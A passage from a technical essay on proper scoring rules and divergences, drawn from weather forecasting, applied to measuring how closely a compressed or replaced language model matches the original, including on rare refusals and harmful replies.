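The quality of a forecast is different from its value to the people who use it. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, describes a weather model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. It would score badly on most measures, yet it could be very useful to someone writing the public forecast. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value. Similarly, many tokens in text are so predictable that almost any replaced model will match the original on them, so those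 matches have little value.

For a replaced model, quality is how well $q$ matches $p$, and value depends on what someone does with $q$. Consistency matters for choosing a score even though a network has no private belief to misreport, because a score that rewards misreporting will also reward a replaced model for being wrong.

### Scores that reward the true probabilities

A scoring rule assigns a penalty $s(q,y)$ when the forecast is $q$ and outcome $y$ occurs. (Some authors use rewards instead, which reverses the signs.) The rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities $p$ can't lower the expected penalty by stating anything else:

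$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[s(p,Y)]\le\mathbb{E}_{p}[s(q,Y)]\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

It is strictly proper if every $q$ other than $p$ has a higher expected penalty.

Some natural rules fail this test. One is the penalty $1-q_y$, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that occurs. In the refusal example, a perfect copy of the original has an expected penalty of 0.182 on tokens sampled from the original. A model that always refuses has a penalty of only 0.100, even though it can no longer give any other kind of reply. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this rule the "linear score" and note that it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the most likely outcomes. The average probability of the correct token is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness.

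Two strictly proper rules are the logarithmic score, $-\ln q_y$, and the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

$$s(q,y)=\sum_i (q_i-e_i)^2$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Under the Brier score, the perfect copy has an expected penalty of 0.182 and the model that always refuses has 0.200, so the copy wins.

### From a score to a divergence

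Even the true probabilities have an expected penalty above zero when the outcome is uncertain. Subtracting that penalty leaves the score divergence:

$$d(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{p}[s(q,Y)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[s(p,Y)]$$

For the logarithmic score, the first term is the cross-entropy of $q$ against $p$ and the second is the entropy of $p$, so the difference is forward KL. Forward KL is therefore the extra penalty for forecasting with the replaced model when the original is the truth. For the Brier score, expanding the square gives an expected penalty of $1-2\sum_i p_iq_i+\sum_i q_i^2$. The true probabilities have an expected penalty of $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, and the difference is

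$$d(p,q)=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$$

In the refusal example, this Brier divergence is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.020$ for replacement A and $0.02^2+0.02^2=0.0008$ for replacement B. B is 25 times closer to the original than A by this measure, but only just over twice as close by forward KL. Like TV, the Brier divergence depends only on differences in probability, but squaring them makes one large shift count more than several small ones with the same total.

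When there are more than two outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only smooth proper score that depends solely on the probability of the outcome that occurred. Computing the cross-entropy increase therefore requires only one probability per position from each model. José Bernardo, who proved a version of this uniqueness result in 1979, argued that only the probability of the actual outcome should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses.

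The logarithmic score also has no upper limit. If the replaced model gives zero probability to a token that the original can produce, its divergence is infinite, while the Brier divergence never exceeds 2. Someone who regards a lost behavior as a disaster may want the infinite penalty, but a single such token can then dominate an average.

Loss recovered has the same form as the skill scores used in meteorology, which rescale an average score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and an ideal one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they use a proper score. For the Brier skill score, however, Murphy found in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. Test texts usually have many thousands of tokens, so impropriety is probably a much smaller problem for loss recovered than the choice of zero baseline.

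### When the outcomes have an order

KL and the Brier divergence treat every wrong token as equally wrong. That makes sense for most words but not for outputs such as ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose the original nearly always gives a rating of 4. One replacement moves 0.10 of the probability from 4 to 5, and another moves 0.10 from 4 to 1. Both have a Brier divergence of 0.020 from the original.

Ranked scores separate them by asking a series of yes/no questions: is the rating at most 1, at most 2, and so on? They add up the Brier penalties for all the questions. With $P_k$ and $Q_k$ for the two models' probabilities of a rating of at most $k$, the divergence is

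$$d(p,q)=\sum_k (P_k-Q_k)^2$$

The move from 4 to 5 changes only the answer to "at most 4", so its divergence is 0.01. The move from 4 to 1 changes three answers and has a divergence of 0.03.

For quantities such as temperature, an integral replaces the sum, which gives the continuous ranked probability score. This score has the same units as the quantity and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the most common score for probability forecasts. It would suit language-model tasks with numerical answers, if the researcher first adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that express each number.

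### Total variation and reverse KL

No proper score has TV as its divergence. To see why, fix two forecasts, $q$ and $q'$, and compare their divergences from the same truth. The expected penalty of the true probabilities appears in both and cancels:

$$d(p,q)-d(p,q')=\sum_i p_i\bigl[s(q,i)-s(q',i)\bigr]$$

The terms in brackets don't depend on $p$. The difference must therefore be linear in $p$, whatever the score.

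With two outcomes, let $p$ be the true probability of the first, and compare forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6. The difference in their TVs is $|p-0.4|-|p-0.6|$, which is not linear in $p$ because it stays at −0.2 until $p$ reaches 0.4, rises to 0.2 at $p=0.6$, and then stays there. The difference in their squared errors is $0.4p-0.2$, which is linear.

In this two-outcome case, the Brier score still ranks forecasts in the same order as TV, since a larger difference has a larger square. But Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1985 result by Robert Nau which implies that no proper score gives the same order as TV for all distributions.

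Reverse KL fails the linearity test too:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q'\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\ln q_i-\sum_i q'_i\ln q'_i-\sum_i (q_i-q'_i)\ln p_i$$

This difference is linear in the logarithms of the true probabilities, but not in the probabilities themselves. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0 at $p=0.5$ and 1.76 at $p=0.1$. A straight line through those points would reach 2.15 at $p=0.01$, but the actual difference is 3.68.

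Reverse KL comes from the logarithmic score if the original model is treated as the forecast and the replaced model as the truth. This fits a company that tests an original model and then releases a compressed copy, because the company relies on the original to predict what the copy will do. Forward KL fits a researcher who studies a replaced model to learn about the original.

The Brier divergence is the same in both directions. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, with two outcomes, any symmetric divergence that comes from a proper score must be proportional to $(p-q)^2$, as the Brier divergence is. Waghmare and Ziegel note that KL is the only f-divergence that comes from a proper score. The f-divergences are a large family that also includes TV and the Hellinger distance, which is based on differences between square roots of probabilities.

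### Exact probabilities and samples

A weather forecaster sees one outcome per forecast and never learns the true probability of rain, but researchers comparing two language models usually have the original's exact next-token probabilities. TV is then a sound measure of distance even though it doesn't come from a proper score, because it is zero for an exact copy and positive for anything else.

The failure matters when researchers have only samples from the original. This happens when a company sells access to a model's text but not its probabilities, or when the comparison covers whole replies, because there are too many possible replies to list. If researchers compare $q$ with the frequencies in a sample of one token $y$, the TV is $1-q_y$. This is the same improper penalty as before, so the model that always refuses would again appear closer to the original than a perfect copy.

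Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, turn this into a general test. Let $\hat p_k$ be the frequencies in $k$ independent samples from $p$. A divergence is $k$-proper if

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(\hat p_k,p)\le \mathbb{E}\,d(\hat p_k,q)\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

so that, on average, no other forecast appears closer to the sample than the truth does. They prove that every score divergence passes for every $k$. The proof is short: the expected penalty of forecasting $\hat p_k$ itself is the same on both sides, and what remains is the ordinary condition for a proper score.

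Other divergences may pass only in the limit of many samples. For an event with a true probability of 0.25, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that a forecast of 0.10 had a lower expected Hellinger distance than a forecast of 0.25 when there were 1, 2, 5, 6 or 10 observations. TV also passes in the limit, since the sample frequencies approach the true probabilities. But researchers may not know whether their sample is large enough, so Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend score divergences.

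Reverse KL does even worse with samples, because it is infinite whenever the replaced model gives any probability to a token that doesn't appear in the sample.

The climate study also suggests a way to judge how small a divergence needs to be. It compared 15 climate models with two reconstructions of past weather, using each year's highest temperature from 1961 to 1990 across much of Europe. Three of the models were about as close to the reconstructions as the reconstructions were to each other, which is the best one could reasonably expect. For a replaced model, the divergence between two separate sets of samples from the original could serve as the same kind of baseline.

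### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single score can't tell a researcher what kind of error a replaced model makes. Meteorologists split the average penalty into three parts:

$$\text{average penalty}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

The calculation of these three terms groups all the cases that received the same forecast. Reliability measures how far the forecast in each group is from the actual frequency, so zero is best. Resolution measures how much the actual frequencies differ between groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event occurs overall, so it is the same for every forecaster.

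Suppose half of a set of requests are clearly harmful and half are borderline. The original model refuses harmful requests with probability 0.9 and borderline ones with probability 0.5. Replacement C refuses both kinds with probability 0.7. Replacement D refuses harmful requests with probability 0.7 and borderline ones with probability 0.3. The table shows how well each model forecasts the original's refusals, using the simpler form of the Brier score for yes/no events, $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the model's refusal probability and $y$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

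| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Replacement C | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Replacement D | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

C and D have the same penalty and the same divergence from the original, 0.04. C refuses at the right overall rate but no longer distinguishes harmful requests from borderline ones, whereas D still distinguishes them but does not refuse often enough. Remapping D's outputs from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 0.3 to 0.5 would fully repair it, but no adjustment to C's output probabilities could restore the distinction. D is therefore the better replacement for explaining how the original recognizes harmful requests.

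This split is harder to use on a whole vocabulary, because two positions almost never receive exactly the same distribution. Researchers would have to choose one event, such as a refusal, and group similar probabilities. On human text, the original model may have poor reliability. A replaced model could then lower the cross-entropy by correcting the original's overconfidence, even if it lost some resolution.

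### Choosing a score means choosing thresholds

The value of a forecast depends on the decisions it informs. Suppose a company can add a filter that costs \$1 per request and prevents a harmful reply that would cost \$100. The filter is worth its price if the probability of a harmful reply is above 1%. This ratio of cost to loss is the company's threshold, $\theta$, and a forecast error matters to the company only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of $\theta$.

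Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, build on a known result that every proper score for a yes/no event, under mild conditions, is a weighted sum over such users:

$$s(q,y)=\int_0^1 s_\theta(q,y)\,h(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $s_\theta$ is $\theta$ if the user acts and the event doesn't happen, $1-\theta$ if the user doesn't act and the event happens, and 0 otherwise. The weight $h(\theta)$ sets how much each threshold counts. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score uses $h(\theta)=1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

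If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, only users with thresholds between the two make a different decision. Each loses $|\theta-p|$ on average, so the divergence is

$$d(p,q)=\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)}|\theta-p|\,h(\theta)\,d\theta$$

For compliance in replacement B, $p$ is 0.001 and $q$ is 0.021. The yes/no Brier divergence is 0.0004, the same as for a change from 0.500 to 0.520. The logarithmic score gives 0.0172 for B's change, about 21 times the 0.0008 it gives for the other. Even so, both divergences look small because few users have thresholds between 0.1% and 2.1%.

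The company with the \$100 loss is one of them. If it studies B to decide whether the original needs a filter, it will buy one and spend \$1,000 per thousand requests to prevent one harmful reply, wasting \$900. If it instead tests the original and releases B, it will skip the filter, and the 21 harmful replies per thousand requests will cost it \$2,100, or \$1,100 more than the filter. A company with a threshold of 5% would make the right decision in both cases.

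Users who don't want to commit to one set of weights can plot the average loss at every threshold, in what Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. A forecaster whose curve is never above another's is at least as good under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. Taggart (2021) shows in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* that a score can also count only a chosen range of thresholds and still reward honest forecasts.

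The curves for A and B never cross. If the event is a refusal, A lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.80 and B lowers it to 0.88. A misleads every user that B misleads, and those users lose the same amount either way, so B is at least as good under every proper score. If the event is compliance, A matches the original exactly and B doesn't, so A is at least as good under every proper score. The ranking therefore depends on which event the user wants to forecast, and for a given event, no change of threshold weights can reverse it.

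## Emphasizing dangerous outcomes without rewarding false alarms

When the ranking of two replacements depends on which event matters, a company that fears harmful replies may want a score that emphasizes them without rewarding a model that predicts harm everywhere. The obvious methods, such as giving harmful replies extra weight or ignoring all other replies, give that model the best grade. Forecasters have long had the same problem and have found scores that avoid it.

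### Grading only the disasters

Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 1% each day. One forecaster says 1% every day, another says 50%, and a third says 99%. Their penalties under the logarithmic score are:

| Forecast | Days with a disaster | Days without one | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.61 | 4.56 |

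The forecast of 1% is correct and has by far the lowest average penalty, but it looks like the worst of the three if we count only the days when disaster struck. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and blamed it for much of the praise for people who "predicted" a crash or a storm. After a disaster, the public looks for people who forecast it, and that always includes anyone who forecasts disasters all the time.

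Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity whose average changes from case to case. Their best forecaster knew the average in each case, while an "extremist" also knew it but always added 2.5 times the quantity's overall standard deviation. Over all cases, the best forecaster had a logarithmic score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30. The ranking did not reverse when outcomes were highly predictable, because the best forecaster could then predict the extreme cases. A reply that a model samples once in a thousand tries is not predictable in this way.

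The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, one whose parameters change over time did best across all quarters, but a simpler model with fixed parameters did best when only the weakest tenth or so of quarters counted. When only the highest inflation values counted, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

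*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons of AI weather models that still graded forecasts only where an extreme had occurred. One of the two also reported a weighted score that avoids the problem, according to *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025).

### Why extra weight on an outcome backfires

A milder approach keeps every case but multiplies the penalty by a weight $w_i$ that depends on which outcome $i$ occurred. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that this makes a proper score improper. The expected penalty becomes

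$$\sum_i p_i w_i\, s(q,i)=W\sum_i \tilde p_i\, s(q,i),\qquad \tilde p_i=\frac{w_ip_i}{W},\qquad W=\sum_j w_jp_j$$

The right-hand side is $W$ times the ordinary expected penalty if the true probabilities were $\tilde p$. Since $s$ is proper, the best forecast is $\tilde p$, not $p$. If a disaster with a probability of 1% gets 99 times the weight of a quiet day, the best forecast is a 50% chance of disaster. If quiet days get no weight, the best forecast is 100%, which is the forecaster's dilemma again.

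The forecasting studies did not test language models, but the same arithmetic applies. A researcher who wants to stress compliance might multiply the "comply" term in forward KL by 100. In the refusal example, replacement B then gets $0.020-0.304=-0.284$, while an exact copy of the original gets 0. The measure ranks B ahead of the exact copy because B complies more often. The lowest possible value goes to a model that begins to comply 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the original. The weights cause this error even when the original's full distribution is known.

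### Keeping detail only where it matters

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, proposed a way around this, the censored likelihood score. It works as follows:

1. Choose a region of interest $R$, which is a set of outcomes.
2. Keep the forecast probability of each outcome in $R$, and merge all the others into a single outcome with probability $1-q(R)$.
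3. Apply the ordinary logarithmic score to this shorter list. The penalty is $-\ln q_y$ if the outcome $y$ is in $R$, and $-\ln(1-q(R))$ if it isn't.

Every case still counts. A forecaster who exaggerates the probability of $R$ pays for it whenever the outcome falls outside, so false alarms have a cost. The score divergence is

$$d_R(p,q)=\sum_{i\in R}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}+(1-p(R))\ln\frac{1-p(R)}{1-q(R)}$$

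With compliance as the region, refusing, hedging and everything else merge into one outcome. The original then has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999, and so does replacement A, which gets a divergence of exactly 0. Replacement B has 0.021 and 0.979, and its divergence is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.021}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.979}=0.017$$

This reverses the ranking by forward KL, where A had 0.039 and B had 0.017. The ranking changed because A's error was all in the merged outcomes and no longer counts. B's value has hardly changed, so someone who accepts any replacement with a divergence below 0.02 would still accept B.

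de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give a similar example with a vase of one silver, two orange and three blue balls. Jim thinks there are one, four and one, and Pam thinks there are two, one and three. Pam's forecast is closer to the truth, with a KL of 0.12 nats against 0.32 for Jim's. But Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball and nothing otherwise, and he has the probability of silver exactly right. With silver as the region, his divergence is 0 and Pam's is 0.07.

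They prove that the same method works for any strictly proper score. Merging the outcomes outside the region and then applying the score gives a proper score whose divergence is zero only when the forecast is right everywhere in the region. Two papers from 2026, *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* and *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, adapt this to forecasts of when an event will happen, for studies that end before every event has occurred. Their scores can check a forecast only over the observed period. Likewise, if a test stops reading each reply after 50 tokens, no score can detect harm that begins later.

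### What the conditional version loses

Diks and colleagues also proposed a conditional likelihood score. The penalty is zero when the outcome is outside the region and $-\ln(q_y/q(R))$ when it is inside. Dividing by $q(R)$ removes the reward for exaggeration, since raising every probability in the region by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. For the same reason, the score does not depend on the total probability $q$ assigns to the region.

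That makes it useless for the refusal example. When compliance is a single outcome, its conditional probability is always 1, and every replacement has a divergence of 0. Splitting compliance into two openings doesn't help much. If the original begins with "Sure" 0.06% of the time and "Here" 0.04%, a replacement that uses them 6% and 4% of the time complies 100 times as often and still has a divergence of 0.

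Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, repair this by adding a second proper score for whether the outcome falls in the region. If that second score is logarithmic, the sum equals the censored score. Allen and colleagues point out that the conditional approach does address the narrower question of how severe an event will be if it happens. A researcher could use it to check whether a replacement, when it complies, does so in the same way as the original. But the conditional score is undefined when a forecast consists of a few samples and none of them falls in the region, because computing it would mean dividing by zero.

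### Charging for false alarms directly

Some users want a larger number for B, not just a zero for A. Holzmann and Klar describe a score, due to Pelenis, that allows this. It keeps the weights on outcomes but adds a charge for the probability that the forecast gives to heavily weighted ones. Its divergence is

$$d_w(p,q)=\sum_i w_i\left(p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}-p_i+q_i\right)$$

Each bracket is zero when $q_i=p_i$ and positive otherwise, so no choice of positive weights can give a wrong forecast a better score than the correct one. With all weights equal to 1, the extra terms cancel and the formula is forward KL. If complying gets a weight of 100 and everything else keeps a weight of 1, A's score stays at 0.039, but B's rises from 0.017 to 1.70. B's term for complying was −0.003 in forward KL, but adding $q_i-p_i=0.020$ makes it positive before the weight multiplies it.

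Another option is to add a multiple of the censored divergence to the ordinary KL, since a sum of proper scores is also proper. B ranks behind A when the multiple exceeds about 1.3. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) uses a mix of this kind for training because earlier work found that weather models trained on a weighted score alone improved in the region of interest but tended to get worse overall.

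### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

When outcomes have an order, Gneiting and Ranjan put the weight on the yes/no questions that make up a ranked score, such as whether a rating from 1 to 5 is at most 2. The divergence becomes

$$d(p,q)=\sum_k w_k(P_k-Q_k)^2$$

The weighted score stays proper because each question has the same weight whatever the answer is. Suppose only ratings of 1 and 2 matter, so the questions "at most 1" and "at most 2" have a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0. Moving 0.10 of the probability from 4 to 5 then gives a divergence of 0, while moving it from 4 to 1 gives 0.02.

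When the region of interest lies above a threshold, the method amounts to raising every lower value to the threshold before scoring. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) does this with rain radar. Radar images contain very low values where there is no rain, and differences among those values had dominated the ordinary score. Allen and colleagues recommend threshold weighting for dangerous weather because it accounts for both the chance of crossing the threshold and how far beyond it the forecast goes. On a severity scale for harmful replies, the dangerous outcomes would also lie above a threshold. The method is less suited to a region in the middle of the scale because, as de Punder and colleagues note, the score still depends on how a forecast divides the remaining probability between values below and above the region.

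### Are weighted scores worth using?

Lerch and colleagues accept that these scores are proper but doubt that they help much. Their argument rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose one of two forecasts is the true distribution and we want to test which. Among tests with the same false positive rate, the one most likely to detect the difference uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasts gave the data. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their ordinary logarithmic scores. A score that merges some of the outcomes discards evidence, so a test based on it can't do better.

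Their simulations also supported this: when the region of interest was extreme, the ordinary logarithmic score detected the difference between the true normal distribution and a heavier-tailed one much more often than the weighted scores did. They then tried a case designed to favor weighting, with 100 observations and two imperfect forecasts that differed only above zero. As the threshold rose, the censored and threshold-weighted scores picked the right forecast more often if the truth had a light tail, but picked the wrong one more often if it had a heavy tail.

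When no observation falls in the region, the data provide no basis for distinguishing the forecasts there, and the forecast that gives the region less probability gets the lower penalty. This bias may also explain the apparent success with the light tail.

Holzmann and Klar reply that weighting is for someone who cares only about one region, not about which forecast is true everywhere. For that person, a forecast that is right in the region and wrong elsewhere is as useful as one that is right throughout. In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues that were meant to favor weighting, all the forecasts were correct outside the upper half, so the weighted scores had nothing misleading to leave out.

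In one simulation, two forecasts were equally far from the truth overall, but one was wrong only below zero and the other only above it. Ordinary scores favored either forecast no more often than chance would. The weighted scores could identify the forecast that was right above zero, although the conditional score lost this ability when very few observations fell in the region.

They found a similar pattern in daily returns on Deutsche Bank shares. Two forecasting models, one with a symmetric distribution and one with a skewed one, had almost the same ordinary score. The censored score significantly favored the skewed model for larger losses. For gains, it favored the symmetric model, but the difference fell just short of the usual level of significance.

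Holzmann and Klar also proved that the censored score gives the most powerful test among tests that compare scores depending only on the region. De Punder and colleagues later extended this result to all tests of that question, and proved that it doesn't hold for the conditional score. In their applications to share prices, inflation and temperature, conditional scores failed to rule out 1.8 times as many forecasting methods, on average, as censored scores did. Adding the missing score for the region's probability reduced this ratio to between 1.2 and 1.3.

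Weighting doesn't always change a ranking. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that the models' ranking stayed fairly consistent as the threshold rose, and that AI models had greater potential accuracy than physics-based models even for record-breaking events. An unchanged ranking is still useful because it rules out the possibility that a good average hides poor forecasts of extremes.

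Holzmann and Klar's case is the more common one for replaced models, because researchers usually compare substitutes that are all wrong somewhere. A is wrong about hedging and B about complying, and an ordinary score adds the two kinds of error together. At a single position, researchers have the original's exact probabilities, so they avoid the difficulty that Lerch and colleagues found with empty regions. They face it again when the region consists of whole harmful replies, which they can only sample. If the original complies once in a thousand replies, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no compliance. On such a sample, a replacement that never complies scores better than an exact copy, and anyone studying that replacement to understand the original would miss the behavior.

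### What scores cannot reveal about tails

Scores cannot assess every property of a distribution's tail. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) study quantities whose value for any mixture of two distributions is the larger of the two distributions' values. One example is the standard measure of how heavy a tail is. They prove that no score can reward a forecaster for stating such a quantity correctly, and that asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem, because forecasts with very different tails can have arbitrarily close expected scores.

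A small forward KL doesn't limit how bad a model's worst possible reply can be. Suppose a replacement behaves exactly like the original except that, once in a billion replies, it answers as a dangerous model would. Its worst possible reply is then as bad as the dangerous model's, yet its forward KL over whole replies is at most about a billionth of a nat. Weighted scores can emphasize the probability of a named harm, but they can't be used to find the worst thing a model might do.

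### Choosing prompts, not replies

Taggart considers ways an evaluator might select cases, using the example of a weather agency that runs a cheap automated rain forecast and a more expensive one. The agency scores both by squared error to find out whether the expensive one is better at predicting heavy rain.

- If it counts only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, the expensive system does best by always forecasting as if heavy rain were certain.
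- If it counts hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, the expensive system can forecast exactly 20 whenever it expects that to beat the automated forecast. It thereby adds cases that it is likely to win.
- If the automated forecast alone decides which hours count, the expensive system can't influence the selection. But the developers of the automated system could avoid any comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

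When researchers compare a replaced model with the original, the original plays the role of the automated system, and nobody adjusts it to escape the comparison. They may therefore test only harmful requests, or only prompts on which the original sometimes complies, as long as they choose the prompts without looking at the replacements. Choosing by what the prompt asks is safer, because selecting by the original's compliance would leave out prompts on which the original never complies but the replacement might.

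Selecting texts by their replies causes the dilemma. Suppose researchers sample 100,000 replies from the original, keep the 100 or so that comply, and compute each model's cross-entropy on the first token. An exact copy of the original gets 6.91 nats, B gets 3.86, and a model that always complies gets 0. A collection of successful attacks on the original is selected in the same way, so it is poorly suited to measuring cross-entropy increase. Researchers can still use it with KL, because an exact copy then gets 0 at every position and no model can score lower.

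### Who chooses the region

The mathematics works for any region, so whoever will bear or answer for the consequences has to choose it. For a compressed chatbot, that would be the company releasing it or a regulator, not the engineer whose compression method is being tested. Waghmare and Ziegel describe proposals to fit a score to the relative seriousness of different errors, or to the decision maker's own utility. The company or regulator should also fix the region before seeing any results. De Punder and colleagues give an example in which each forecast's own central range serves as its region. This makes the score improper, and a forecast with half the true variance can then score better than the true distribution. Defining the region as the tokens to which the *replaced* model assigns high probability would carry the same risk.

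An unforeseen harm falls outside the region by definition. Suppose replacement E moves 0.05 of the probability from refusing to "other", and the replies that begin this way turn out to reveal private data, which nobody had thought to test for. The three divergences are:

| Replacement | Forward KL | Censored, region = comply | Complying weighted by 100, with a charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (more hedging) | 0.039 | 0 | 0.039 |
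| B (more complying) | 0.017 | 0.017 | 1.70 |
| E (unforeseen harm) | 0.034 | 0 | 0.034 |

The censored score treats E as a perfect copy because it merges everything outside the region, as the user asked. Forward KL and the weighted score with a charge detect the change in E, but they score it slightly lower than A's harmless hedging. A researcher would have to read E's replies to learn which of the two changes matters.

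## What a small divergence guarantees about rare outputs

An ordinary divergence, unlike a censored score, covers every outcome, so a small value limits how likely any event can become, even one nobody thought to test for. But for rare events, this limit is much weaker than one would expect from such a small value.

### Caps on a one-in-a-million event

Suppose an event has probability $u$ under the original model and $v$ under the replaced model. Merging all outcomes into two, "event" and "no event", never increases TV, and *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves the same for KL in either direction. The full divergence is therefore an upper bound on the two-outcome divergence, and we can solve for the largest $v$ that this bound allows.

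Let $u$ be one in a million.

- A TV of 0.05 means that $v-u\le 0.05$, so the event's probability could rise to about 5%.
- A forward KL of 0.01 nats means that $u\ln\frac{u}{v}+(1-u)\ln\frac{1-u}{1-v}\le 0.01$. Because $u$ is so small, the first term hardly counts. That leaves $-\ln(1-v)\le 0.01$, which allows about 1%.
- A reverse KL of 0.01 nats means that $v\ln\frac{v}{u}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-u}\le 0.01$. For small $v$, the left side is about $v(\ln\frac{v}{u}-1)$, and the cap is about 0.16%. It is lower because the large log-ratio now has the weight $v$ instead of $u$.

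Rényi divergences penalize large ratios more heavily. With the replaced model first, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,p)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i q_i^{\alpha}\,p_i^{1-\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes reverse KL. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it becomes the maximum log-ratio, $\ln\max_i (q_i/p_i)$. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence never falls as the order rises, and that merging outcomes never increases it. At order 2 it has a simple form:

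$$D_2(q\,\|\,p)=\ln\Bigl(1+\sum_i\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}\Bigr)$$

With two outcomes, the sum is $(v-u)^2/(u(1-u))$. If $u$ is one in a million, an order-2 divergence of 0.01 therefore allows $v$ to reach about 100 in a million. If no outcome's log-ratio exceeds 0.1, $v$ is at most $e^{0.1}u$, or about 1.1 in a million.

The table adds the caps for an event of one in a billion.

| Measured divergence | Cap if the event was one in a million | Cap if it was one in a billion |
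|---|---|---|
| TV of 0.05 | 5% | 5% |
| Forward KL of 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Reverse KL of 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Rényi of order 2, replaced model first, of 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.0003% |
| Maximum log-ratio of 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a billion |

Under TV and forward KL, the cap on an event's new probability is nearly the same however rare the event was. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million event at most doubles in probability, forward KL would have to be below about 0.0000003 nats. Even the 0.004 nats of Helcig and colleagues' quantized model is about 13,000 times that limit.

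Which model comes first also matters for the Rényi caps. With the original first, an order-2 divergence of 0.01 allows the replacement to give a rare output a probability of about 1%, no better than forward KL. A maximum log-ratio of 0.1 in that direction allows 9.5%, because it limits only how much probability an outcome can lose.

These caps are worst cases, and we can't tell from KL alone how close a replacement is to its cap. A replacement reaches the cap only if it raises the probability of the one event and lowers the probability of everything else by the same proportion. In the refusal example, replacement A has a forward KL of 0.039 nats, which would allow compliance to rise from 0.1% to about 4.3%, but its compliance hasn't changed. Replacement B has a forward KL of only 0.017 nats, but its compliance is almost exactly at its cap of 2.1%.

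The stricter measures do rank A closer to the original than B. The order-2 divergence is 0.12 for A and 0.34 for B, and the maximum log-ratio is 0.75 for A and 3.04 for B. Neither measure accounts for the importance of compliance, so both would give the same result if the event that became 21 times as likely were harmless, such as an unusual greeting.

### Pinsker's inequality and yes/no judgments

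No event's probability can change by more than the total variation distance (TV), so Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, gives one limit for every event, common or rare. It holds for KL in either direction. A KL of 0.01 nats limits the change to about 7 percentage points. This limit is nearly exact for an event with a probability of 50%, but it is much too loose for a one-in-a-million event, whose probability can rise to at most 1% at the same KL.

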